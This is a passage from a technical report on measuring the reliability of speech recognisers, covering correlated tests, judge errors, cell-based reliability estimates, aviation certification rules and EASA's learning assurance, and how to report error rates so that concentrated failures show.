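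Records of past use show only part of the profile, since they leave out people who have given up on the system. Privacy rules can also forbid companies to keep the content of calls, as the FCC's do for captioned telephone calls. The profile differs between customers too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that testers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

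### Independent tests

Recording 30,000 different speakers is expensive, so a tester might record 300 people who each say 100 utterances. Utterances from the same person tend to succeed or fail together, because they share an accent, a voice and often a microphone. The correlation ρ measures how strong this tendency is, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of a speaker's utterances have the same result). With m utterances per speaker, a standard approximation for the number of independent tests that n utterances are worth is

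n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 5,000. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

A correlation of 0.05 between failures on the same speaker's utterances is large when failures are rare. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and one of a speaker's utterances fails, any other utterance by that speaker has about a 5% chance of failing, 500 times the average.

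Testers also can't estimate the correlation from an error-free test, because every result is the same. They have to take it from other data or assume the worst case, in which the system works perfectly for most people and fails every time for a few. The 30,000 error-free utterances then count as only 300 tests, one per speaker, and the upper bound on the share of people whom the system always fails is 1%.

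Adding speakers helps much more than adding utterances. If 3,000 people each say ten utterances, the total is still 30,000, but at the same correlation they are equivalent to about 20,700 independent tests. In the worst case, the share of people whom the system always fails is at most 0.1%.

Tests can also depend on each other because they share equipment or text, as in ClearCaptions' 600 test calls, which came from ten scripts. A related problem arises in cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train a model on most of a data set and test it on the rest. The training sets overlap, so the results are not independent, and more rounds do not necessarily add evidence (Gorriz, 2026, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*).

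### A reliable judge

The formula applies only to failures that the judge detects. If the judge notices only a share s of the failures, the upper bound becomes 3 / (n × s). For 30,000 tests without a detected failure, the upper bound is 1 in 5,000 if the judge notices half of all failures, and 1 in 1,000 if the judge notices a tenth.

These corrections assume that the judge misses failures at random. But a human transcriber who does not know a surname may write the same familiar but wrong name as the recogniser, and the test then records a success every time the surname occurs. The reference text can also be wrong, as some of Kestrel's Russian readings were in Sproat and Jaitly's test.

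False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures. A judge who wrongly rejects one correct transcript in 1,000 will report about 30 failures in 30,000 tests even if the system is perfect. A second person can review those 30, but finding missed failures requires a second check of transcripts that the first judge accepted.

For some software, a program can check the test results. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes testing a control algorithm against a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the algorithm should do. One processor core ran and checked 320 cases a second, so 30,000 would take about a minute and a half. No formal specification exists for a correct transcript of a conversation, so someone has to listen to the 83 hours of audio and write down what the speakers said, or the tester has to rely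 on an automatic judge, which makes errors of its own.

People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Fox and colleagues' count of faulty medical notes depended so heavily on how strict the judge was that a certificate without a judging rule would be almost meaningless.

### An unchanged system

Strictly, the bound applies only to the version tested. Commercial services can change without notice, and most of the hallucinations that Koenecke and colleagues found in Whisper's transcripts were gone later the same year. That change was an improvement, but a certificate for the earlier version would have been just as outdated if the service had got worse.

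The version includes everything that affects the output, such as the speech detector, the word list, the prompt and the settings. In the dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues, changing how the speech detector was used was alone enough to make Whisper lose many whispered words.

Fixing a failure can invalidate the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failure. The problem is greater for learned systems, because retraining a network on a few missed names changes weights it also uses for other words. A tester who adds the passes from before a fix to those from after it is combining results from two different systems.

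Testing the new version on the old recordings saves the cost of transcription. However, developers who know which recordings failed can tune the system to them, and the recordings no longer represent actual use. Fresh recordings avoid this, but a supplier who submits enough versions can still pass by chance. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and each tested on a new set of 30,000 recordings. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An authority that allows repeated attempts has to require more tests each time, or at least count the attempts.

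Certificates often last longer than software versions. The FCC's 2026 certification of ClearCaptions runs until March 2031, and speech recognition will probably change during those five years.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

If the profile may change, one solution is to measure the failure rate for each kind of input separately and combine the rates afterwards. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed a detailed version of this idea for classifiers, which are systems that assign each input to a category. Their method works as follows:

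1. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells that are so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. They use a sample of inputs to estimate the share of actual use that falls into each cell.
3. They take the correct label for a cell from labelled examples in it. If it has none, they let the classifier vote, by running it on random inputs from the cell and taking its most frequent answer. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they assume that the classifier always fails there.
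4. They generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
5. They multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and add up the results.

If cell i has a share Op_i of use and a failure rate λ_i, the overall failure rate is

λ = Op_1 × λ_1 + Op_2 × λ_2 + … = Σ Op_i × λ_i

This sum has the same form as the one that splits a word error rate into strata. If the profile changes, the assessor can insert the new shares and keep the failure rates. The calculation also includes the uncertainty of each estimate, so it gives an upper confidence bound on λ.

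Zhao and colleagues tried the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes, and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

| Data | Error rate on the test set | Average failure rate of the cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
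| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The weighted rate for the points is higher than the plain average because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The cells' failure rates are much higher for images because the method also tests slightly altered versions of each image, and small alterations often cause errors in image classifiers.

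The result for the points also calls for caution, because the upper bound at 97.5% confidence was 0.490%, only just above the estimate, while the error rate on the test set was 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But if the test points came from the same profile, their error rate should be close to the true failure rate. Unless the test set was very small, the narrow bound probably reflects the method's assumptions more than certainty about the classifier.

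The assumption about unlabelled cells is the most troublesome for concentrated failures. If a classifier is wrong about every input in a region with no labelled examples, it will vote for the wrong label, the method will treat that label as correct, and the region's measured failure rate will be zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such regions exist, and suggest finding a way to detect them so that people can label them.

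They list several other difficulties:

- Estimating the profile is hard when an input consists of many numbers. The data at hand may also not reflect actual use, because developers often collect equal amounts of each category.
- Nobody knows exactly how inputs vary within a cell in practice. The method treats all inputs in a cell as equally likely.
- Failures within a cell may be so rare that finding them takes a great deal of computation.
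- The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions per dimension give 100 cells in two dimensions and 10 million billion in sixteen.

For the images, they therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They calculated no upper bounds for these. They suggest, as one cautious option, examining cells that cover 99% of use and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. That assumption alone would add one percentage point to the failure rate, which is 100 times the total that a claim of 1 in 10,000 allows.

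All of this is harder for speech, because one second of audio commonly consists of 16,000 numbers and a recogniser produces a text, which may have several acceptable forms, rather than one of ten labels. An assessor could replace tiny cells with broad strata such as whispered speech, telephone calls or names, but inputs within a stratum can differ greatly in difficulty. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to underwater and ground vehicles. They described testing by operational profile as "still in its infancy" for learned components, and knew of only two other recent studies that explicitly used a profile in testing.

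### Reliability for a specified user

Zhao, first author on the 2021 method, later argued in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) that a language model has no single reliability, and proposed that assessors state reliability for specified users and conditions of use. Two people can experience different failure rates with the same version of a model because they ask for different things and have different requirements.

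Zhao illustrates the effect of the profile with GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The expected score is 87% for a user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, and 59% for a user with the opposite mix. Both figures are correct for the same model, so neither retraining it nor improving the test would remove the difference.

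The profile must also describe how people express each request. Zhao cites a study in which format changes that preserved the meaning altered one language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Similarly, Zoom did far worse when people whispered a passage than when they read it aloud. A profile that listed only the content of the messages would treat the two readings as the same input.

Zhao distinguishes tests that search for faults, which should use difficult and unusual inputs, from tests that estimate reliability, which need inputs in realistic proportions or a way of correcting for the difference. The number of faults doesn't indicate reliability well because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years,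 whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

Zhao illustrates a properly stated claim with a language model that answers customers' questions about their bills. The company accepts a particular version for a particular group of customers only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Serious failures include wrong advice about a bill, disclosure of private account details and a false report that a problem is solved. If tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, the company should not accept the system, even though the estimate is below the limit. The evidence would be insufficient for acceptance, but it would not prove that the system is too unreliable. With 27 serious failures in 1,500 independent conversations, the estimate would again be 1.8%, but the upper bound would be just under 2.5%.

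All the figures in this example are invented. Zhao presents the approach as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole. The approach does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the inputs most likely to fail and does not follow any operational profile.

The approach would be hardest to apply to small groups of users, for whom little data exists. Zhao suggests statistical methods that partly pool data across groups while keeping the differences and the uncertainty visible. Such methods usually pull the estimate for a small group towards the average. If a recogniser works well for most people but badly for the few with a speech disorder, this could make it look better for that group than it is. Zhao accepts that the right result is sometimes a cautious bound or a statement that the evidence does not support the claim.

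The argument implies that an authority has to name the users, the use, the version and the failures that each certificate covers. A hospital could then see that a certificate for English-language consultations in a quiet room is little evidence of reliability in telephone calls with patients who have had a stroke. But every additional use needs its own evidence, and suppliers have little reason to pay for tests on groups that bring in few customers.

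### Where statistical testing works

The objections to error-free tests apply to claims that go beyond the evidence. For modest targets under stated conditions, the argument remains valid, and the alternative is often a guess. Ashmore, of Britain's defence research laboratory, shows how a guess can mislead engineers. Suppose a system fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the backup at 1 in 100. If the engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will try to improve C. But if tests can support only a rate of 1 in 100 for the program, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C, and deserve attention first. Even an estimate correct only to within a factor of ten would help the engineers choose what to improve.

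Ashmore notes that 4.61 million error-free tests support a claim of one failure in a million at 99% confidence, and that many small programs can run that many tests. But for a program that runs continuously and must meet an hourly failure rate, the same claim would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

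Designers can also avoid depending on extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. For a dictated prescription, a pharmacist could do this by checking the drug and the dose without relying on the same transcript.

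A taxi company that wants to know how often its recogniser gets the pick-up street wrong can come close to meeting all four premises. It can draw a random sample from its own bookings, so the profile is right, and use only one booking per caller, so the tests are nearly independent. The driver finds out where the passenger actually was, so the results can be judged reliably as long as the sample includes calls in which no taxi ever found the passenger. The company can also refuse updates to the recogniser during the test. If it finds five or fewer wrong streets in 1,050 bookings, it can claim with 95% confidence that the recogniser gets the street wrong in at most 1% of bookings.

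The company can then keep checking a few hundred bookings a month. The evidence accumulates until the supplier changes the system, and then the company starts counting again. The company can also watch for changes in the profile, such as more calls from noisy streets or in other languages. Zhao and colleagues point out that estimating a profile does not require labelled data, so the company doesn't need correct transcripts for this.

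The claim would still apply only to callers as a whole. About 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria, so if they called as often as everyone else, about two of the 1,050 bookings would come from them. To judge how well the recogniser works for these callers, the company would have to test it with many more of them.

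## Air traffic control speech recognition and aviation's certification rules

In air traffic control, a speech recogniser that gets one digit wrong can send an aircraft to an altitude that another aircraft is using. Aviation authorities therefore require more than a low error rate before they approve software, and most of their requirements concern how engineers built it.

Controllers direct aircraft by radio in short, standardised messages. Each message names an aircraft by its callsign and gives an instruction, often with a value such as an altitude or a radio frequency. The callsign is usually an airline's radio name and a number. The pilot repeats the instruction (the readback), and the controller listens for mistakes. A speech recogniser can save the controller from typing the instruction into a computer, or show the pilot what the controller said.

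### One digit in a message

Suppose a controller says "Good morning Alpine three two one, descend flight level one two zero". Flight level 120 is about 12,000 feet. Controllers usually keep aircraft that are close horizontally at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the next aircraft down may be at flight level 110.

| Recogniser's error | Wrong words, of 12 | WER | Effect if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
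| Leaves out "good morning" | 2 | 16.7% | None |
| Writes "one one zero" for the level | 1 | 8.3% | The computer has the aircraft descending 1,000 feet too far |
| Writes "three two five" for the callsign | 1 | 8.3% | The computer assigns the descent to another aircraft |

The harmless error has twice the word error rate (WER) of the two dangerous ones. *ATCCaps* (2026), which describes a speech data set built around callsigns, therefore argues that a recogniser for air traffic control has to preserve the details that determine an instruction's meaning and its effect on safety.

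Digits, unlike street names, give the recogniser plenty of examples to learn from, because they are among the most common words in these messages. But "one one zero" is as normal a phrase as "one two zero", and the rest of the sentence rarely shows which is right. Someone who has only the transcript therefore usually can't correct a wrong digit.

### Scoring whole instructions

An evaluator can score instructions instead of words. The system extracts the callsign, the type of instruction and the value from each message, and the evaluator puts the result in one of three classes:

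- **Correct:** all three parts match what the controller said.
- **Wrong:** the system outputs an instruction with at least one false part.
- **Rejected:** the system outputs nothing, for instance because its confidence is too low.

The three shares add up to 100% of the instructions the controller gave. Instructions the system invents need a separate count because the controller never said them.

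A recogniser with a low word error rate (WER) can still get a high share of instructions wrong. In the example, eight words carry the content: "Alpine three two one", "descend" and "one two zero". If a recogniser gets 3% of words wrong and the errors are independent, about 22% of such messages will contain at least one error in those eight words. If it gets 1% wrong, about 8% will.

Separating wrong from rejected instructions matters because a controller can see that an entry is missing and type it in. Suppose one system gets 950 of 1,000 instructions right, gets 40 wrong and rejects 10, while another gets 920 right, gets 5 wrong and rejects 75. The first has the higher share of correct instructions, but if the controller overlooks one wrong entry in ten, it leaves eight wrong instructions in the computer for every 2,000 spoken, while the second leaves one. A fair comparison needs all three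 shares, since a system that rejected everything would never be wrong.

Callsigns also allow an error check that most dictation lacks, because the radar system already identifies the aircraft in the area and the recogniser can choose from that short, current list. *ATCCaps* cites earlier systems that used callsign knowledge during transcription, or surveillance data to correct the transcript afterwards.

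*Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) describes a model that also uses the instruction itself and the aircraft's positions. An instruction to descend to 12,000 feet makes sense only for an aircraft above that altitude, which may rule out most of the callsigns on the list. According to the paper, the model can identify the callsign even when the transcript is completely wrong (a WER of 100%). In that case, however, it infers the callsign from the traffic situation rather than from the audio. If the controller gives an unusual instruction or confuses two aircraft, the most plausible callsign may not be the one the controller said. Evaluations should therefore include unusual instructions and count how often the model chooses a wrong callsign when it should have rejected the message.

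### Noise, accents and unfamiliar airports

Developers optimise most of these systems for standard conditions. The same paper points out that three data sets they commonly use, ATCOSIM, AIRBUS and ATCO2, were not designed to test unusual cases. The data sets often lack very noisy recordings, although such noise occurs in operation and can cause hallucinations or a sharp loss of accuracy. ATCOSIM consists of clean speech from simulations, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a system will handle a faint radio signal with engine noise.

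Accents are a second source of difficulty, since an international airport receives pilots from all over the world. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) focuses on this problem. Local names are a third source, because each airport has its own taxiways, waypoints and regular airlines, and a recogniser trained at one will not have learned the names used at another.

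An evaluator can test for this by keeping all recordings from certain airports out of the training data. As with speakers, the number of airports then matters more than the number of recordings. If a recogniser works well at all three held-out airports, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of airports where it would do badly is still 63%, even with 100,000 test messages from each. This assumes the three are a random sample of airports, which is generous if the developer chose them for convenience.

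### How aviation approves conventional software

The main standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C. Ground systems follow similar rules with levels of their own. The process starts with the consequences of a failure, which determine how strict the rest has to be:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
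| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | The standard sets no objectives |

Engineers then write down what the software has to do, for example "sound the alarm if the aircraft has left its assigned altitude and the pilot has not switched the alarm off". They break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code for those, and write tests for each requirement. They also record which code and tests belong to each requirement, so that an inspector can trace the links in either direction. Code that can't be traced back to a requirement is suspicious, because nobody asked for what it does.

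The coverage rules check whether the tests have exercised the code. At level A, the tests have to show that each of the alarm's two conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one in which both conditions hold and the alarm sounds, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails and the alarm stays silent. For a decision with ten conditions, as few as 11 tests may be enough, instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

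An authority that accepts software at level A has evidence that the requirements are complete, the code implements them, and the tests found no departures from them. It does not have an average error rate or a measured probability of failure. This approach is partly a response to the limits of testing that Butler and Finelli described. The evidence is still indirect, and Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about relying on a good development process apply to conventional software as much as to learned systems.

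### Why trained weights do not fit

The standard assumes that the code determines what the software does. In a neural network, the code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, and the behaviour depends on the weights, the numbers learned in training. Processing a few recordings would run nearly every line of a recogniser's code. The same recordings would run the same lines even if an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers and the output became gibberish. Code coverage figures would therefore be almost no help in judging whether the recogniser works.

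Tracing requirements fails for a similar reason. An inspector can point to the line in a rule-based text normaliser that turns "kg" into "kilograms", but no single weight in a recogniser is responsible for recognising "two" correctly, and the same weights contribute to thousands of other words. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, adds that a network often has millions of intermediate values without individual meanings, so examining every path through the system is infeasible.

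Engineers cannot write detailed requirements for a speech recogniser. They can require it to get 99% of callsigns right, but they use machine learning because they cannot specify which sound waves count as "Alpine". In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and wrote that no certification method for such systems existed at the time. They conclude that a specification for a learned system has to include its data and training process as well as its code. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus and Thales, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) likewise stress that data rather than instructions determine how these systems behave.

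In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise writes that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

### What the European regulator asks for instead

EASA set out its alternative in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The agency calls the approach learning assurance. It keeps the idea of documented, systematic development but extends it to the data and the training. An applicant has to meet a list of objectives, of which these bear most directly on concentrated failures:

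- **A defined operating domain.** The applicant lists the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, with their ranges and the links between them. For a recogniser, these could include airports, radio quality, background noise, accents and speaking speed.
- **Data that cover the domain.** The applicant checks that the data are complete, representative and correctly labelled, and can trace them back to their source. The test data must have no examples in common with the training data. If a bad test result leads the developers to change the system, they may need a new test set.
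- **Tests throughout the domain.** The applicant shows that the model remains stable in normal and extreme conditions, and also tests it on inputs from outside the domain.
- **A claim about new data.** The applicant gives a bound on how much worse the model could perform in operation than in development.
- **A frozen model.** EASA does not accept systems that continue to learn after approval.

The first three objectives can expose failures that an average hides, but only under conditions that somebody lists. If the applicant lists accents as part of the domain, for example, the tests have to cover them. EASA warns that simple lists of parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can write down every background. Speech has the same problem, since accents do not lie on a scale with a minimum and a maximum.

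EASA also initially excludes systems trained on labelled examples, which include most recognisers, from the two highest assurance levels on aircraft, A and B, and from the corresponding levels on the ground. This rules out any recogniser whose error could directly cause a crash. The means of meeting the hardest objectives do not yet exist, and EASA plans to revisit the limit as experience accumulates.

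*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use to meet the objectives. Two applicants could therefore present quite different evidence for the same objective, and the authority would have to judge whether each applicant's is enough.

### The bound on performance with new data

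Learning theory offers a formula for the fourth objective, and EASA's concept paper includes one version. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in operation is below

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how complicated the patterns are that the model could fit. More data make the bound tighter, and a more flexible model makes it looser.

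For large networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose d is one million, which is small for a modern recogniser, and the developer has ten million training examples. At 95% confidence, the bound is 55 percentage points, so a model with a 3% error rate in training could have an error rate of up to 58% in operation. The developer would need about 124 billion examples to bring the bound below one point. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

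The alternative is a bound from a separate test set, which does not depend on the model's complexity. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n independent test examples by at most √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)], with confidence 1 − δ. About 15,000 examples are enough to limit this margin to one percentage point with 95% confidence. If none of the 15,000 failed, the 3/n rule would give a much tighter limit on the true error rate, one in 5,000.

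Like the 3/n rule, both formulas assume that the examples match actual use, so they cannot bound the error rate at an airport missing from the data. EASA's concept paper describes a more informative analysis of a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The system's developers examined performance separately on runways that were in the network's training data and on runways that were not. An applicant with a speech recogniser could do the same for airports.

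### The rules in late 2026

The concept paper is not yet binding. EASA intends it as guidance until formal rules exist and describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA (2026) announced a draft third issue and invited comments until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to systems that operate without a person present.

On 10 November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The specifications form a general framework, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply it to individual areas of aviation in 2026. EASA's overview from September 2026 mentions only the first proposal. In the same month, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency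 as still working on applying the framework to individual areas.

The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first task was to establish why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI, the subject of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The new standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. At the time, the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

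EUROCAE's consultation notice calls ED-324 a "process standard", so, like DO-178C, it will mainly govern how developers work. This can prevent many mistakes, such as testing on training data. But a well-documented process can still produce a recogniser that fails on one accent, so the authority also needs the separate test results.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

If nobody can test every kind of input in advance, a system could try to detect unfamiliar inputs in operation and reject them. EASA's concept paper describes a detector that estimates the probability that data are familiar. The runway system switches off its output when it detects an unfamiliar image or estimates that its own uncertainty is high. A recogniser could similarly leave a field empty when a transmission sounds unlike anything in its training data.

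It is hard to show that the detector works, because developers have to choose the unfamiliar data they test it on. A detector that catches whispers, music and foreign languages may still miss a faulty microphone that nobody included. The test gives a failure rate only for the chosen examples. More varied tests would help, but Tambon and colleagues found that the research they reviewed lacked diversity in its data sets and models.

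It may not be clear which inputs should count as unfamiliar. Valentin describes inputs that combine two features found separately in the training data but never together. For example, the data might include Scottish accents at one airport and the taxiway names of another, but no Scottish pilot saying those names. The system would be useless if it rejected every new combination, but it cannot handle all of them. Valentin also notes that simple detectors often give overlapping scores to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

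Because most transmissions are familiar, a detector for unfamiliar ones can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of transmissions are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. In 10,000 transmissions, it flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct, so controllers may start to ignore them or ask for a higher threshold, which would make the detector miss more unfamiliar transmissions.

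Detectors also do not catch errors on ordinary input. A recogniser can still transcribe "one two zero" as "one one zero" in a clear recording of a familiar controller. Checks on the output are more useful for these errors. A program can reject a callsign that matches no aircraft in the area, an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft, or a radio frequency that no nearby control unit uses. Like the grammar that stops a text normaliser from reading kilograms as milligrams, these checks apply to every input, familiar or not, and an engineer can inspect them. They also fit the conventional certification rules, because each check is a requirement with its own code and tests.

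These limits can miss errors because many wrong outputs are permissible. If Alpine 321 and Alpine 325 are both in the area, the check accepts either callsign, and flight level 110 is as valid as 120. The limits remove absurd errors, which a controller would probably notice anyway, but leave plausible ones.

### Advice that a person checks

These gaps are a reason to begin with systems that only advise. EASA's concept paper gives the example of a speech recognition system that recognises a radio frequency in the controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before tuning the radio. EASA places this system in Level 1, the paper's lowest category of AI, because the pilot makes the decision.

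There is a reasonable case for approving such a system. The pilot still hears the message and reads it back to the controller, so the existing protection remains. If the recogniser fails completely, the pilot tunes the radio as before. If a wrong frequency gets through, the pilot usually calls, gets no sensible answer and returns to the previous frequency. Operating at this level would also produce the records of real errors that authorities need before they can consider more ambitious uses.

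However, the pilot's check is weakest when the audio is poor, which is when EASA expects the system to be useful. The recogniser is then more likely to be wrong, and the pilot is less able to tell. Suppose 95% of messages are clear, and the recogniser gets 2% of these wrong and the pilot overlooks 5% of the errors. In the other 5% of messages, the recogniser gets 20% wrong and the pilot overlooks half of the errors. About 0.6% of all messages then end with a wrong frequency, and 84% of those have poor audio. Multiplying the recogniser's error rate by the pilot's miss rate, each averaged over all messages, would give only 0.2%.

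EASA lists complacency and over-reliance as risks of this system, and warns in its 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An authority could require tests in which pilots receive deliberately wrong suggestions, with results for clear and poor audio reported separately. It could also require the pilot to read the frequency back before the suggestion appears, so that the readback reflects what the pilot heard.

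EASA says that a system that displays the frequency for the pilot to tune by hand will need a different level of assessment from one that enters it automatically once the pilot accepts it. The pilot accepts by pressing a button, which takes less attention than dialling six digits.

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, another of EASA's examples, receives its route over the radio, reads it back to the controller and steers the aircraft along it, while the crew monitors the system and can take over. The readback gives the controller a chance to catch a wrong taxiway. But the crew no longer has to work out the route, so it has less reason to notice when the system gets it wrong.

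## How to report error rates so that concentrated failures show

An authority that wants to know how a recogniser copes with poor audio, rare names or a particular accent has to specify which figures suppliers must report. Suppose a supplier tests a recogniser for medical dictation on 5,000 utterances of 20 words each, or 100,000 words in all. The test contains 97,900 common words with an error rate of 2.5%, 2,000 names of people and places with an error rate of 22%, and 100 drug names, of which the recogniser gets 10 wrong. For simplicity, none of the errors is an inserted word. The overall word error rate (WER) is

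(2,448 + 440 + 10) / 100,000 = 2.9%

A fuller report on the same invented test could look like this:

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall WER | 2.9% (2,898 of 100,000 words) | 2.8 to 3.0% |
| Common words | 2.5% (2,448 of 97,900) | 2.4 to 2.6% |
| Names | 22% (440 of 2,000) | 20.2 to 23.9% |
| Drug names | 10% (10 of 100) | 5.5 to 17.4% |
| Worst stratum | Names, 22% | as above |
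| Mean error rate of the worst 5% of utterances | 37% | |
| Utterances lost entirely | 0.8% (40 of 5,000) | 0.6 to 1.1% |
| Serious errors in all other utterances | 148 | |
| WER if the system declines the 5% of utterances it is least sure of | 2.0% | |

### Error rates by stratum, with counts and intervals

The error rate of a stratum is the number of wrong words x divided by the number of words n. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, in which p = x / n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

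[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails for small strata. If the recogniser got all 100 drug names right, the formula would give an error rate interval of 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the system perfect.

The counts matter as much as the rates. A buyer who reads "10% on drug names" might conclude that the system is better at drug names than at names of people and places, and the intervals support that. But the true error rate for drug names is still uncertain, because the upper end of its interval is three times the lower end.

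Both formulas assume that the words are independent tests. If ten people each said ten of the drug names, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 words would count as about 53 independent ones and the interval would run from 4.4% to 21.0%.

A common remedy is the bootstrap. A program draws whole utterances at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test. It calculates the error rate of this set, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Mansoor and colleagues did this with 2,000 repetitions in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, the dictation study. Zoom's WER of 34.7% on whispered messages has a wide interval, 19.2 to 60.2%, because a few lost messages account for many of the errors. If the whispered messages were of average length, treating each word as independent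 would give a margin of only about two points either way. The bootstrap can't account for variation that is missing from the data, which here includes differences between readers, because all 16 whispered messages came from one reader.

A stratum can also contain concentrated failures. The 100 drug names might be ten drugs, each mentioned ten times. If the recogniser always gets one drug wrong and the other nine right, the stratum's error rate is 10%, but a doctor who prescribes that drug will see the recogniser get its name wrong every time. The report should therefore state how many different drugs and speakers each stratum contains.

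### The worst stratum, gaps and ratios

Long lists of error rates by group are hard to compare between systems, so evaluators often reduce them to one number. However, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech systems, found that most studies only list each group's error rate, which leaves readers to combine the figures themselves. It recommends explicit measures, such as the largest gap in error rate between any two groups.

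*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) used three such measures: the WER of the worst group, the gap between the worst and best groups, and the ratio between them. Pruning removes parts of a network so that it needs less computation to run. The table shows how pruning affected Whisper large for the two ethnic groups the study compared throughout, with gaps and ratios calculated from the study's figures.

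| | No pruning | Lightest pruning | Heaviest pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, all speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| WER, Black speakers | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| WER, Asian speakers | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Gap | 13.5 points | 15.0 points | 24.5 points |
| Ratio | 1.99 | 2.15 | 1.92 |

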